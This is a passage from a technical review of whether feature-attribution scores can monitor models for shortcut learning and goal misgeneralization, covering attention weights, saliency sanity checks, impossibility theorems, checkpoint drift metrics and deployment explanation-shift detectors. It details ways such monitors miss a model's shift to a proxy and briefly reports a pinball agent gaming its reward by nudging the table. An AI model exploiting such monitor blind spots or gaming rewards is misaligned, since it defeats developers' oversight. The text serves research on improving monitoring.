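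Later work questioned how much the adversarial test shows. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the new model has to copy the original's mistakes too, which pushes it toward similar patterns in the data. It also argues that a large difference in attention doesn't show whether the new weights are a worse explanation or another good one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and sentence inference and could not produce clearly different attention. Attention may be harder to manipulate in tasks where the model has to find a particular piece of text.

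### Attention in large language models

Transformer language models have many layers, each with many attention heads. At each position in the text, a head compares a query vector with a key vector for each earlier position, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to combine a third set of vectors, called values. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152 sets of weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

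Much of this attention goes to the first token, regardless of the token's meaning. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes these "attention sinks" to the order in which such models process text. Every later token can attend to the first, which cannot attend to them, so the first becomes a convenient place to put surplus attention. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also concludes that sinks do not depend on meaning. Discarding them would be risky, though, because *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that the sink holds information about the whole input and influences what the model writes.

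Recent experiments have also found large gaps between the attention an input receives and its effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, whose inputs are numbered coefficients. The researchers measured each input's effect by patching, which replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from another run. Input 31 had the largest effect, but it received less than 1% of the attention in the head they examined. Input 11 was one of the two inputs with the most attention across all layers, but not one of the ten with the largest effects. Attention did correctly show that the prime-numbered inputs mattered as a group.

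*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted while a model was failing at its task. Only one kind affected the model's behavior, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. The comparison used only 36 matched cases. It also averaged attention over the heads in one layer, so individual heads may have tracked the effect better.

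Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that the choice of attention heads matters. They asked the language model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three field-goal distances in the text, while two heads in other layers focused on apparently unrelated passages. Averaging over all the heads would dilute the useful head's weights.

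Their method instead learns how much weight to give each attention head. The researchers delete random parts of many training texts and record how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. They fit one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sum of a passage's attention across heads predicts the effect of deleting that passage. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights and the coefficients. It was about as accurate as methods that run new deletions for every text, and several times more efficient.

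Attention can therefore indicate reliance fairly well once it is calibrated against ablations, but the coefficients are fitted to one model. If further training changes what the heads do, the old coefficients may become wrong just when a monitor needs them, so they would have to be refitted at each checkpoint. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also predicts ablation effects from attention, in a model that reasons about images. Its predictor is trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so its predictions may be less reliable when the model starts to make mistakes.

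Ablations also have problems. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradient scores in seven language models on four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens for each text. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the high-scoring tokens did, so 50% is no better than chance.

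When the researchers deleted the other tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had win rates below 50%. Most of these involved gradient scores, which often favored function words at the start of a sentence. In the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", for example, attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive", but the gradient highlighted "a" and "movie".

The results also depended on how the researchers removed tokens. On a sentence-inference task, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% when they deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. For a Qwen model on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both and trusting the result only when the two methods agree. They also found no detectable correlation between win rates and how well the highlighted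 words matched those that people had marked as important, so a map's plausibility to people is not good evidence that it is faithful to the model.

### Maps that barely change when the weights are scrambled

A monitor that compares checkpoints needs attribution scores that change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods fail this requirement in image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer or block at a time from the output back, and recomputed the attribution maps at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change a lot.

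Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, even with the whole network randomized. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", even though it comes from the picture and not from what the model learned.

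After the researchers scrambled the model's weights, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient×input looked much the same, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if an image has pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1), where the zeros are the background, a linear model with weights (0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.4) has gradient×input scores of (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4). If scrambling changes the weights to (−0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 0.5), the scores become (0, 0, −0.4, 0.5). Both maps highlight the last two pixels and leave the background blank, so they look alike if the display shows only the size of each score, even though both nonzero scores have changed sign.

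In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorized their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests, and in its image experiments every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the data. If an image contains one main object, that object will probably stand out in any map. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object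 and passed. So a method that fails the original test can still be informative about other images.

The most serious risk for a monitor is missing a change in the model, so guided backpropagation would be a poor choice. A monitor should compare signed scores numerically, because people looking at the maps would miss a change of sign. Developers could also test a monitor by randomizing the weights in one layer of a copy of the model and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. Passing this test would not prove much, because a model that gradually adopts a proxy changes far less than one with random weights.

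A faithful score can also cause a false alarm. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that many methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, give importance to features with no statistical connection to the right answer. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from their clothed weight and the weight of their clothes. Even if clothing weight is statistically unrelated to body weight, the correct rule subtracts it from clothed weight, so its coefficient is −1. An attribution score would correctly show that the model relies on clothing weight, and someone might mistake this for a shortcut.

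### Equal scores, different behavior

Even when scores accurately explain one output, they may not predict what the model will do with a different input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove this for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing at inferring the model's behavior.

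Two functions of a single input show how this can happen:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x − x²

With a baseline of 0, the integrated-gradients score at x = 1 is the average gradient between 0 and 1. The gradient of f is always 1, so its score is 1. The gradient of g is 2 − 2x, which falls steadily from 2 to 0 and averages 1, so its score is also 1. Completeness alone guarantees that the scores match, because both functions rise from 0 to 1 and have only one feature. But if x increases to 1.5, f rises to 1.5 and g falls to 0.75.

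A rule that uses only the score will flag both functions equally often. If it flags g as dangerous 90% of the time, it will also flag f 90% of the time, so it does no better than guessing here.

The same example can describe a model that changes during training. Let the model be (1 − t) × f(x) + t × g(x), where t grows from 0 to 1. At x = 1, the output and the integrated-gradients score are both 1 at every checkpoint. At x = 1.5, the output is 1.5 − 0.75t. Once t passes two-thirds, this is less than 1, so raising x from 1 to 1.5 now lowers the output. A monitor that probes only x = 1 would detect no attribution shift between checkpoints, before or after this reversal.

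In the earlier two-feature example, attribution predicted what would happen when the features separated, but only because the models were linear. The theorems show that this prediction can fail for networks whose output can change nonlinearly between the training input and the new one.

The theorems show what is possible within a class of models, not that attribution usually fails. Ordinary training may rarely produce networks that compute such awkwardly shaped functions. Several image studies found that attribution correctly identified shortcuts, which suggests that the scores are often useful. But goal misgeneralization involves behavior that the training data did not determine, so developers have less reason than usual to assume that the model's behavior will follow the same trend outside that data.

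*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for strongly correlated features, as a proxy and the intended feature are in training. No ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes the ranking more stable but removes the information a monitor needs. In the two-feature example, the average for models A and B is (0.5, 0.5), although A is safe and B is not.

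### Narrower questions that have reliable answers

The theorems do not rule out using attribution to answer narrower questions. The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in the input. At x = 1 it is 1 for f and 0 for g, so it distinguishes the two functions, which integrated gradients could not do. But it is not reliable for larger changes. Suppose a third function equals x up to 1.1 and then falls with a slope of −1. At x = 1 it has the same gradient and integrated-gradients score as f, but at x = 1.5 its output is 0.7, while f's is 1.5.

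Restricting the model also helps. If developers know that it is linear, they can work out from its weights how it responds to any change, however large. This helps little with large language models, but some models that make predictions from tables of data are linear or nearly so.

For other models, the most direct approach is to make the change and run the model. Evaluating f and g at 1.5 settles the question. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the task is defined concretely, repeated runs can do better than more complicated attribution methods. For example, a developer might want to know the share of movie reviews in which replacing a director's name with another lowers a classifier's output by more than 0.1. The developer can make the replacement in randomly chosen reviews and count how many show a drop that large. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 reviews are enough to estimate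 the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within one. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or the length of the reviews.

The number of runs grows quickly when nobody knows which change to test. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that testing each part of a model separately takes one run per part, but a complete account needs every combination, or 2ⁿ runs for n parts. Likewise, a 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of words. It is also difficult to remove part of a language model's text cleanly. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes a step of a model's written reasoning by setting the attention to it to zero and rescaling the rest, much as Serrano and Smith did. But the method ignores any information from the removed step that later steps may already contain.

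Attribution can reduce the number of runs needed by suggesting which words to test. For a 500-word text, a developer could delete only the 20 highest-scoring words, one at a time, which takes 20 runs instead of 500. The deletions would show whether those words matter, but not whether the list omits the most important word. In nearly a third of Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, a random list would have been a better starting point.

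## Tracking attribution between checkpoints during fine-tuning

Developers who do not know which words to test can instead recompute attribution on a probe set at each checkpoint and look for changes before they deploy the model.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attribution between checkpoints of text classifiers during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The experiments, which include a planted shortcut, concern shortcut learning rather than goal misgeneralization, but they are the most direct test so far of an attribution shift that arises in training.

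### How explanation drift works

After each epoch (one pass through the training data), Dhayalkar computes a gradient×input score for every token in each probe text and converts the scores into shares of the total. If Eⱼ is the score of token j, its share is

|Eⱼ| / (|E₁| + |E₂| + …)

The drift for a text x at epoch t is

dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(shares at epoch t, shares at epoch t − 1)

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only how the tokens rank by importance. The explanation drift, Dₜ, is the average of dₜ(x) over the probe set.

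Dhayalkar then looks for the epoch at which drift becomes low and stays low, and calls it the reasoning stabilization point. In the formula, it is the first epoch t for which

(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁ + … + Dₜ₊w₋₁) / w ≤ τ

In the experiments, the window w is 2 and the threshold τ is the median of all drifts in the run, which avoids tuning τ on out-of-distribution data. Dhayalkar interprets the model as relying on a stable set of evidence by this point. If drift continues afterwards while accuracy barely improves, the model may be moving toward unreliable cues.

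The experiments fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, to classify whether a movie-review sentence is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Training lasted five epochs, with three random seeds per setting, and the probe set was 500 validation examples. Drift fell early, and the stabilization point came at epoch 3 in every run. Accuracy rose by at most one percentage point after that.

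For the shortcut runs, Dhayalkar put a token that gave away the label in front of 80% of the training texts. The validation texts had no such tokens. Dhayalkar also took 200 training texts that contained the token and measured its share of the attribution at each epoch. In the plotted runs, this share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high. Average validation accuracy was:

| Model and task | No shortcut, epoch 3 | No shortcut, best | Planted token, epoch 3 | Planted token, best |
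|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.2% | 91.2% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.1% | 88.9% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.4% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.2% | 91.4% | 88.6% | 88.8% |

### Why the stabilization point was always epoch 3

The stabilization point was 3.0 in all the runs, so it did not distinguish those with the planted token from those without it. The formula makes this result almost inevitable. Five epochs give four drifts, D₂ to D₅. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The threshold is their median, 0.35. The average of D₂ and D₃ is 0.5, which is too high. The average of D₃ and D₄ is 0.35, which just meets the threshold, so the stabilization point is epoch 3.

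Any other series of steadily falling drifts would give the same stabilization point, because the window that starts at epoch 3 contains the two middle values, whose average is the median. In a run of 21 epochs, steadily falling drifts would put the point at epoch 11. Training the same model for longer would therefore give a later stabilization point, even if the first five epochs were identical.

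The median also can't be computed until the run ends, so the stabilization point can't be used to decide when to stop training early. A threshold taken from previous runs would solve this. More seriously, the formula checks a single window and ignores what comes after it. If a model switched to a shortcut late in training, the drifts might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The median would again be 0.35, but the first window would average 0.25, which would put the stabilization point at epoch 2, before the largest change.

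### What the drift score can miss

The full drift curve contains more information than the stabilization point, but it had little chance of showing the shortcut in these experiments. Dhayalkar computed drift on validation texts that did not contain the planted tokens, so attribution could not shift to them. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents kept an attraction to crosses from earlier training, but attribution could not show it when their current mazes had no crosses.

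Rank correlation could miss the shortcut even in texts that contain it. Suppose three tokens have 40%, 35% and 25% of the attribution at one epoch and 90%, 7% and 3% at the next. The model now seems to depend almost entirely on the first token, but the order has not changed, so the drift is zero. Yet drift rises if a dozen unimportant tokens swap ranks. The shares also leave out the sign of each score, so drift can stay the same when a token switches from supporting a label to opposing it.

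In the two-feature model from the first section, rank correlation would remove the lead time. As the weights move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the first feature ranks higher until the weights pass (0.5, 0.5), so drift stays at zero until the model starts to get (1, −1) wrong. Dhayalkar mentions cosine similarity as an alternative, which would work better here. Cosine drift between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is about 0.11, and at (0.6, 0.4) the model still gets (1, −1) right.

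A single drift number also doesn't show what the model has started to use. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) describes a more informative measure for image classifiers. It sorts image regions into recurring types, averages the attribution within each type, and subtracts one checkpoint's averages from the next one's. Someone could then see, for example, that attribution had moved from animals to backgrounds, and judge whether that made sense.

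### The planted token and clean accuracy

The token's share of attribution was the most useful number in Dhayalkar's shortcut runs, although it has the weaknesses of gradient scores already described. But a developer can compute it only if they know which token to measure. A developer who knew that could also put the wrong token in front of some validation texts and see whether the model's labels changed. Dhayalkar did not report this test, so the study does not show when the token first caused a wrong output, and nobody can calculate a lead time.

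Accuracy also partly revealed the problem. At epoch 3, the models trained with the token were 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points less accurate on clean validation texts than those trained without it. These gaps are larger than the variation between seeds. However, a developer who had trained only the faulty model would have nothing to compare it with, and might see nothing wrong with an accuracy of 88%.

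Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they planted a shortcut by adding an unusual quotation mark to 10% of the training examples whose answer was "follows". DistilBERT's accuracy on ordinary validation examples was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% without the shortcut. But when the researchers added the mark to every example in a harder test set, the model answered "follows" every time. Attribution would be most valuable in cases like this, where a shortcut barely changes accuracy on ordinary examples but completely controls the output when it appears. Du and colleagues did not track attribution to the mark from epoch to epoch.

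### Shortcuts that are stable from the start

Du and colleagues noticed that models learn shortcuts first, and concluded that attribution should change least on the examples a model solves by shortcut, so low drift is not necessarily reassuring. For each training example, they compared the model after the first epoch with the final model after six. If the two gave different labels, the example scored 0. If the labels matched, its score was the cosine similarity between the two models' integrated-gradients attributions. They treated a high score as a sign of a shortcut.

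They combined this with a list of the 5% of words most strongly associated with each label in the training data. These were mainly function words, numbers, punctuation and negations such as "not" and "never". In 51% of the sentence-pair examples, at least one of the two words with the highest attribution was on the list.

To test whether models learn such examples first, the researchers split the training data into a shortcut half and a hard half. Training on the shortcut half quickly raised validation accuracy, but accuracy fell when they then trained on the hard half.

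They also used the scores to train a better model by making it less confident on examples that looked like shortcuts. With the stability score alone, BERT's accuracy on a harder test set rose from 75.4% to 76.5%. When they shuffled the combined scores among the examples, accuracy fell to 73.7%, so stability seems to contain information about shortcuts. The evidence from HANS, a second challenge set, is weaker. The stability score raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, but shuffled scores raised it too, to 55.3%.

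If shortcuts usually take hold in the first epoch, Dhayalkar's drift curve starts too late, because its first value compares epoch 1 with epoch 2. Developers would need to save several checkpoints within the first epoch and compare them with the model before fine-tuning. They would then see a large change, but every model changes a lot at that stage.

Low drift in the middle of training is also weak evidence that nothing will go wrong. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* found that gridworld agents often kept an inferior policy for a long time and then switched quickly to a better one. A switch to a worse goal might be just as sudden. If checkpoints are widely spaced, a monitor could detect no change at one checkpoint and a finished change at the next.

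### Healthy learning also changes attribution

Records of game-playing agents cover more training than five epochs of fine-tuning. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the source tags in the horse pictures, also followed six networks as they learned the brick-breaking game Breakout. They saved each network 200 times during training and ran every version on the same 1,000 frames, half from early in a game and half from late. The frames came from games played by a fully trained network, so they included situations that a network early in training would never reach.

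The researchers computed attribution with layer-wise relevance propagation and adjusted each object's score for its size:

relative relevance = (object's relevance / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object that covers 2% of the screen and receives 10% of the relevance has a score of 5. The ball's score rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle's score rose a few epochs later. From about epoch 40 to about epoch 80, attribution shifted to the edges of the brick wall, where the networks were learning to dig a tunnel. Once the ball gets through a tunnel, it bounces around above the bricks and earns points quickly.

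These changes came before changes in behavior, as a warning should, but play then improved. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever attribution moved would have raised one at each step of successful learning. The timing also varied between networks, so developers would have trouble defining a normal schedule and watching for departures from it. A network with fewer layers focused on the ball and paddle about five epochs later, and networks that trained on a larger store of past games discovered the tunnel later and more abruptly.

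The attribution method also mattered. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain gradients, the tunnel received no attribution at any stage, so the change in strategy did not show up.

A similar shift occurred in a pinball game, where the outcome is more questionable. After long training, attribution concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and largely left the flippers. The network had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. This is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, because the game did reward nudging. In both games, attribution moved toward the places where points were available, so calling one shift progress and the other cheating depends on a view of how people should play pinball.

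The Breakout networks also had a failure that these curves could hardly have predicted, because the curves measured attribution to the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, and the failure occurred when the ball was gone. After losing a ball, a fully trained network sometimes moved its paddle to the edge of the screen and never launched another ball. The game resumed only if an occasional random action launched one. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the network had learned to launch a new ball early in a game but did not carry this over to the late stages, where it had seldom needed to. This failure was a lack of skill rather than the pursuit of another goal.

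In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues used a different method and found large changes in attribution during ordinary learning. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's action scores changed, so their maps are a form of ablation. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents concentrated on the shield above their ship and fired without aiming. Later versions tracked individual targets. Attribution also changed during training in a non-game example from *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), where the attribution of a network that classifies elliptic curves was unstructured noise after one epoch and concentrated on the small primes by the seventh.

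Greydanus and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding pixels that revealed which action an expert agent would choose. They trained some agents with correct hints and others with random ones. The two kinds played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but their maps differed clearly in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind, 35% picked the agent with random hints as the more robust. After they saw the maps, 58% did. The dependence was therefore visible before any failure, but the researchers found it by comparing two finished agents, one of them unaffected, rather than by tracking a shift during training.

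### Looking for a reference

If attribution always changes during training, a monitor needs a way to tell whether it is changing in the right direction. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict where expert human players look in six Atari games. They measured how well its predictions matched attribution maps from reinforcement learning agents, which they made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The average correlation between predictions and maps rose from 0.17 in untrained agents to 0.32 in trained ones. During training, this match followed the game score closely, with an average correlation of 0.81.

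This close relationship makes human gaze a good indicator of skill, but goal misgeneralization leaves skill intact. An agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun would still have to look at buzzsaws and enemies, as a human player does. Gaze would also have to reveal something that the score did not, and Guo and colleagues did not look for cases where gaze and score diverged.

They did examine the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps became less like human gaze, which suggests that the agents had overlooked something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps became more like human gaze. In one example, the agent attended to the approaching ghost as a person would and ran into it anyway. A monitor that treated a drop in similarity as a warning would miss failures of this kind. These shifts also occurred between inputs, moments before the mistake,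 rather than between checkpoints.

Other runs of the same training could also serve as a reference. Guo and colleagues found that maps from agents trained with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.92, so a run that departed from the others would stand out. But if the training data favor a proxy, most runs will probably learn it. For example, if all the CoinRun agents being compared were trained only on levels with the coin at the end, running to the end would look normal.

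*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) tracked attribution in CoinRun. The study trained five kinds of agent for a million steps each on ten levels and made attribution maps at five points from the start of training to near the end. The maps of an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity gradually focused on platform edges and collectible items. The maps of an agent trained with DQN, a simpler method, stayed diffuse, and its reward stayed low.

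Clear maps did not guarantee the best play, since two other agents earned the highest and steadiest rewards. More importantly, Pandev did not move the coin. Growing attribution to collectible items, though encouraging, does not show that an agent is learning the intended goal, because the earlier CoinRun network also gave the coin positive attribution and then ran past it. Finding out whether these shifts predict failure would require testing each checkpoint on levels with moved coins and comparing when attribution first changes with when the agent first fails. The levels and the agents already exist, so this experiment would take fairly few resources.

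### Tracing a shortcut back to a stage of training

A different kind of attribution assigns responsibility to parts of the training process instead of parts of the input. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a finished model would behave if one stage of its training had not happened. For a stage S, the effect is

effect of S = γ(final model) − γ(model trained without S)

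where γ is a measure of performance, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Retraining the model without each stage would be expensive. The researchers instead record how much each update changed the model's weights, estimate how later updates carried that change forward, and multiply the result by the sensitivity of γ to the final weights.

They applied this to a version of the language model Gemma 3 that they fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. In the training data, mentions of race, gender or religion are correlated with toxicity, so a model can use them as a shortcut. They divided training into ten stages and estimated how each one affected the model's tendency to predict these mentions instead of toxicity. Eight stages strengthened the tendency and two weakened it. The tendency decreased when they retrained the model without the three stages that had strengthened it most,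 and increased when they left out the two that had weakened it. They got similar results for a face classifier that was supposed to recognize blond hair and could use gender as a shortcut.

The retraining makes this better causal evidence than a change in a heat map. The evidence also suggests that a shortcut may build up over most of training, with no single moment that should trigger a warning. The influence of one training example on another can also peak sharply or change sign as a model moves from one stage of learning to the next, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*.

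The method of Zhang and colleagues has two drawbacks as an early warning. It starts from the finished model, and it can't measure anything until someone names the suspected shortcut. If a direct test had shown that the shortcut was there, the method could still help developers find and remove its cause before deployment.

Its estimates are also less certain for early stages, because errors can grow exponentially with the number of updates that follow. In a three-stage experiment with the face classifier, the correlation between estimated effects and actual retraining was 0.55 for the first stage and 0.84 for the last. However, a similar experiment with chest X-rays had its lowest correlation in the last stage. Du and colleagues' results suggest that models learn many shortcuts right at the start of fine-tuning, where the method's error bound is loosest.

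## Attribution monitors for deployed prediction models

The fine-tuning studies compared checkpoints of a model that was still changing. After deployment, a model's weights usually stay fixed and only the incoming data change, so any shift in attribution comes from the inputs. Most research on monitoring attribution after deployment concerns models that make predictions from tabular data, such as which payments are fraudulent. This research deals with ordinary loss of accuracy, not goal misgeneralization, but it is the area where companies have made attribution shift a routine alarm.

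The alarms are attractive because true outcomes often arrive late. Google Cloud notes that in fraud detection, credit lending and online advertising, they may not be known for days, weeks or months. An alarm on the day a model starts to fail would therefore come long before anyone could measure the failure. Its lead time, as defined here, would still be zero, because the model would already have produced wrong outputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* focuses on the moment just before a prediction reaches users, when an operator could still withhold it.

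### Telling old explanations from new ones

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) defines explanation shift as a difference between a model's attribution scores on data like its training data and its attribution scores on new data.

To detect explanation shift, they compute Shapley values for a held-out validation set from the same source as the training data, and for the new data, which need no labels. They mark each row of Shapley values as old or new, train a second classifier, often a simple logistic regression, to predict the mark, and test it on rows it has not seen. If the classifier does no better than chance, they conclude that the model is using both sets of data in the same way. If it does better, explanation shift has occurred, and the classifier's coefficients show which columns are responsible.

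They measure the classifier's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random new row above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Cardozo and colleagues used a similar classifier to separate shortcut models from clean ones, whereas the classifier here separates two sets of inputs to the same model.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict the product of two independent columns, then gave the columns a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. A standard statistical test on 50,000 samples found no difference in either column by itself (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but it did find a difference in the attribution scores (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The scores changed because they depend on the product of the columns, whose average rises when the columns are correlated.

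The model's predictions shift for the same reason, so attribution may not be necessary to notice the change. In a similar experiment, the researchers gradually raised the correlation between the columns and measured how closely each monitor's output correlated with the size of the change. The correlation was 0.99 for the explanation shift detector, 0.97 for a simple distance between old and new predictions, and only 0.01 for a column-by-column comparison of inputs.

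The result was different with US income data, where the detector did slightly worse than a column-by-column comparison of inputs. The researchers trained models on data from White people and added a growing share of people from another group to the new data. The detector's correlation with that share was 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the column-by-column comparison. The shift was also fairly small, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.63 across 42 combinations of model and detector.

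A third set of tests applied models trained on 2014 census data from California to new data from 2018. For a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where place of birth was the most important column. For a model that predicted whether people commuted for more than 20 minutes, they changed most in Kansas. The same change in population can evidently affect two models differently, and a monitor that tracks only inputs can't detect that difference.

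The synthetic and income tests compare the size of the alarm with how much the researchers changed the data, but not with how much accuracy the model lost, which a warning of failure would have to predict.

### Three changes to a linear model

A linear model shows why explanation shift and loss of accuracy can come apart. If the columns are independent, the Shapley value of column i is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − meanᵢ)

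where wᵢ is the column's weight and the mean comes from the training data. Suppose a model predicts delivery time as 3 minutes per kilometer. It also receives a warehouse code but gives it a weight of zero. In the training data, the average distance is 2 km and the average code is 5. A delivery of 4 km gets a prediction of 12 minutes, and its scores are 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 for distance and 0 for the code.

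| What changes | Input monitor | Attribution monitor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company renumbers its warehouses, so the average code becomes 50 | Alarm | Quiet | Unchanged |
| Customers live farther away, so the average distance becomes 4 km | Alarm | Alarm | Unchanged if deliveries still take 3 minutes per km |
| Couriers switch to motorbikes and take 1 minute per km | Quiet | Quiet | Falls |

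Attribution monitors work best in cases like the renumbered warehouses, where the column that changed is one the model doesn't use. The input monitor raises an alarm, while the column's attribution score stays at zero. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this on a synthetic dataset. When they shifted an unused column, the inputs clearly changed but the explanations and predictions did not.

When customers live farther away, the average attribution score for distance rises from 0 to 6, and the monitor raises an alarm although the model still works. Mougan and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a model adds two columns and the columns swap ranges. The attribution scores change, but the predictions are still correct and have the same distribution. The paper presents this as evidence that attribution is more sensitive than a comparison of predictions, but it is a false alarm for someone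 who wants a warning of failure.

The motorbikes are an example of concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but their link to the right answer changes. The model still predicts 12 minutes for a 4 km delivery that now takes 4 minutes. The distance score is still 6, because the model, the input and the training average have not changed. A better attribution method would not help, since the score already describes the model correctly.

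Mougan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, writing that their approach "cannot detect concept shifts" and that it is "not able to predict the degradation of prediction performance" when data change. They claimed more in 2022, when the workshop version of *Explanation Shift* presented the method as potentially a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing techniques. The 2025 paper calls it a more sensitive indicator of changes in the model's behavior, and cites proofs that nobody can reliably predict a loss of performance from unlabeled data without assumptions about how the world has changed.

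### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Concept shift matters here because a proxy can fail in this way. Distance was a good proxy for delivery time until the couriers changed vehicles. If a model's inputs include the proxy but nothing that shows the proxy has stopped working, its attributions will stay the same while its outputs become wrong.

Goal misgeneralization is sometimes less hidden than this. In CoinRun, the image shows both the coin and the end wall, so the full input still determines the right behavior when the coin moves. Moving the coin changes the relationship between the two objects, which an attribution monitor could detect, depending on how it compares attribution scores.

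The detector could easily miss model B's failure in the two-feature example. In training, the model's scores are (0.1, 0.9) or (−0.1, −0.9). When the features separate, they become (0.1, −0.9) or (−0.1, 0.9). Each feature still has the same two scores, but they are paired differently. No straight line separates the old pairs from the new ones, so a logistic regression would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 even though every output of model B now has the wrong sign. A more flexible classifier could tell the pairs apart, but it would do so just as easily for model A, which is still right every time.

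The choice of Shapley values adds another complication, because some explanation shifts may reflect relationships in the data and not anything the model does with them. In a preprint of the same paper, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) say that they used observational values, which cannot tell model A from model B on ordinary training data. Their mathematical argument that the scores of a linear model react to a new correlation between columns also depends on using observational values. With the formula above, the distribution of each column's scores would not change.

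### Which change does the damage?

Even a justified alarm doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) address this in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* by attributing the model's estimated loss, a measure of its error, instead of its output.

Their method matches each new input to a similar old one using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of data into another with the least total change. It assumes that the new input has the same correct answer as its match. It then resets some features to their old values and measures how the loss changes. The Shapley values of these changes show how much of the extra loss each feature's shift caused.

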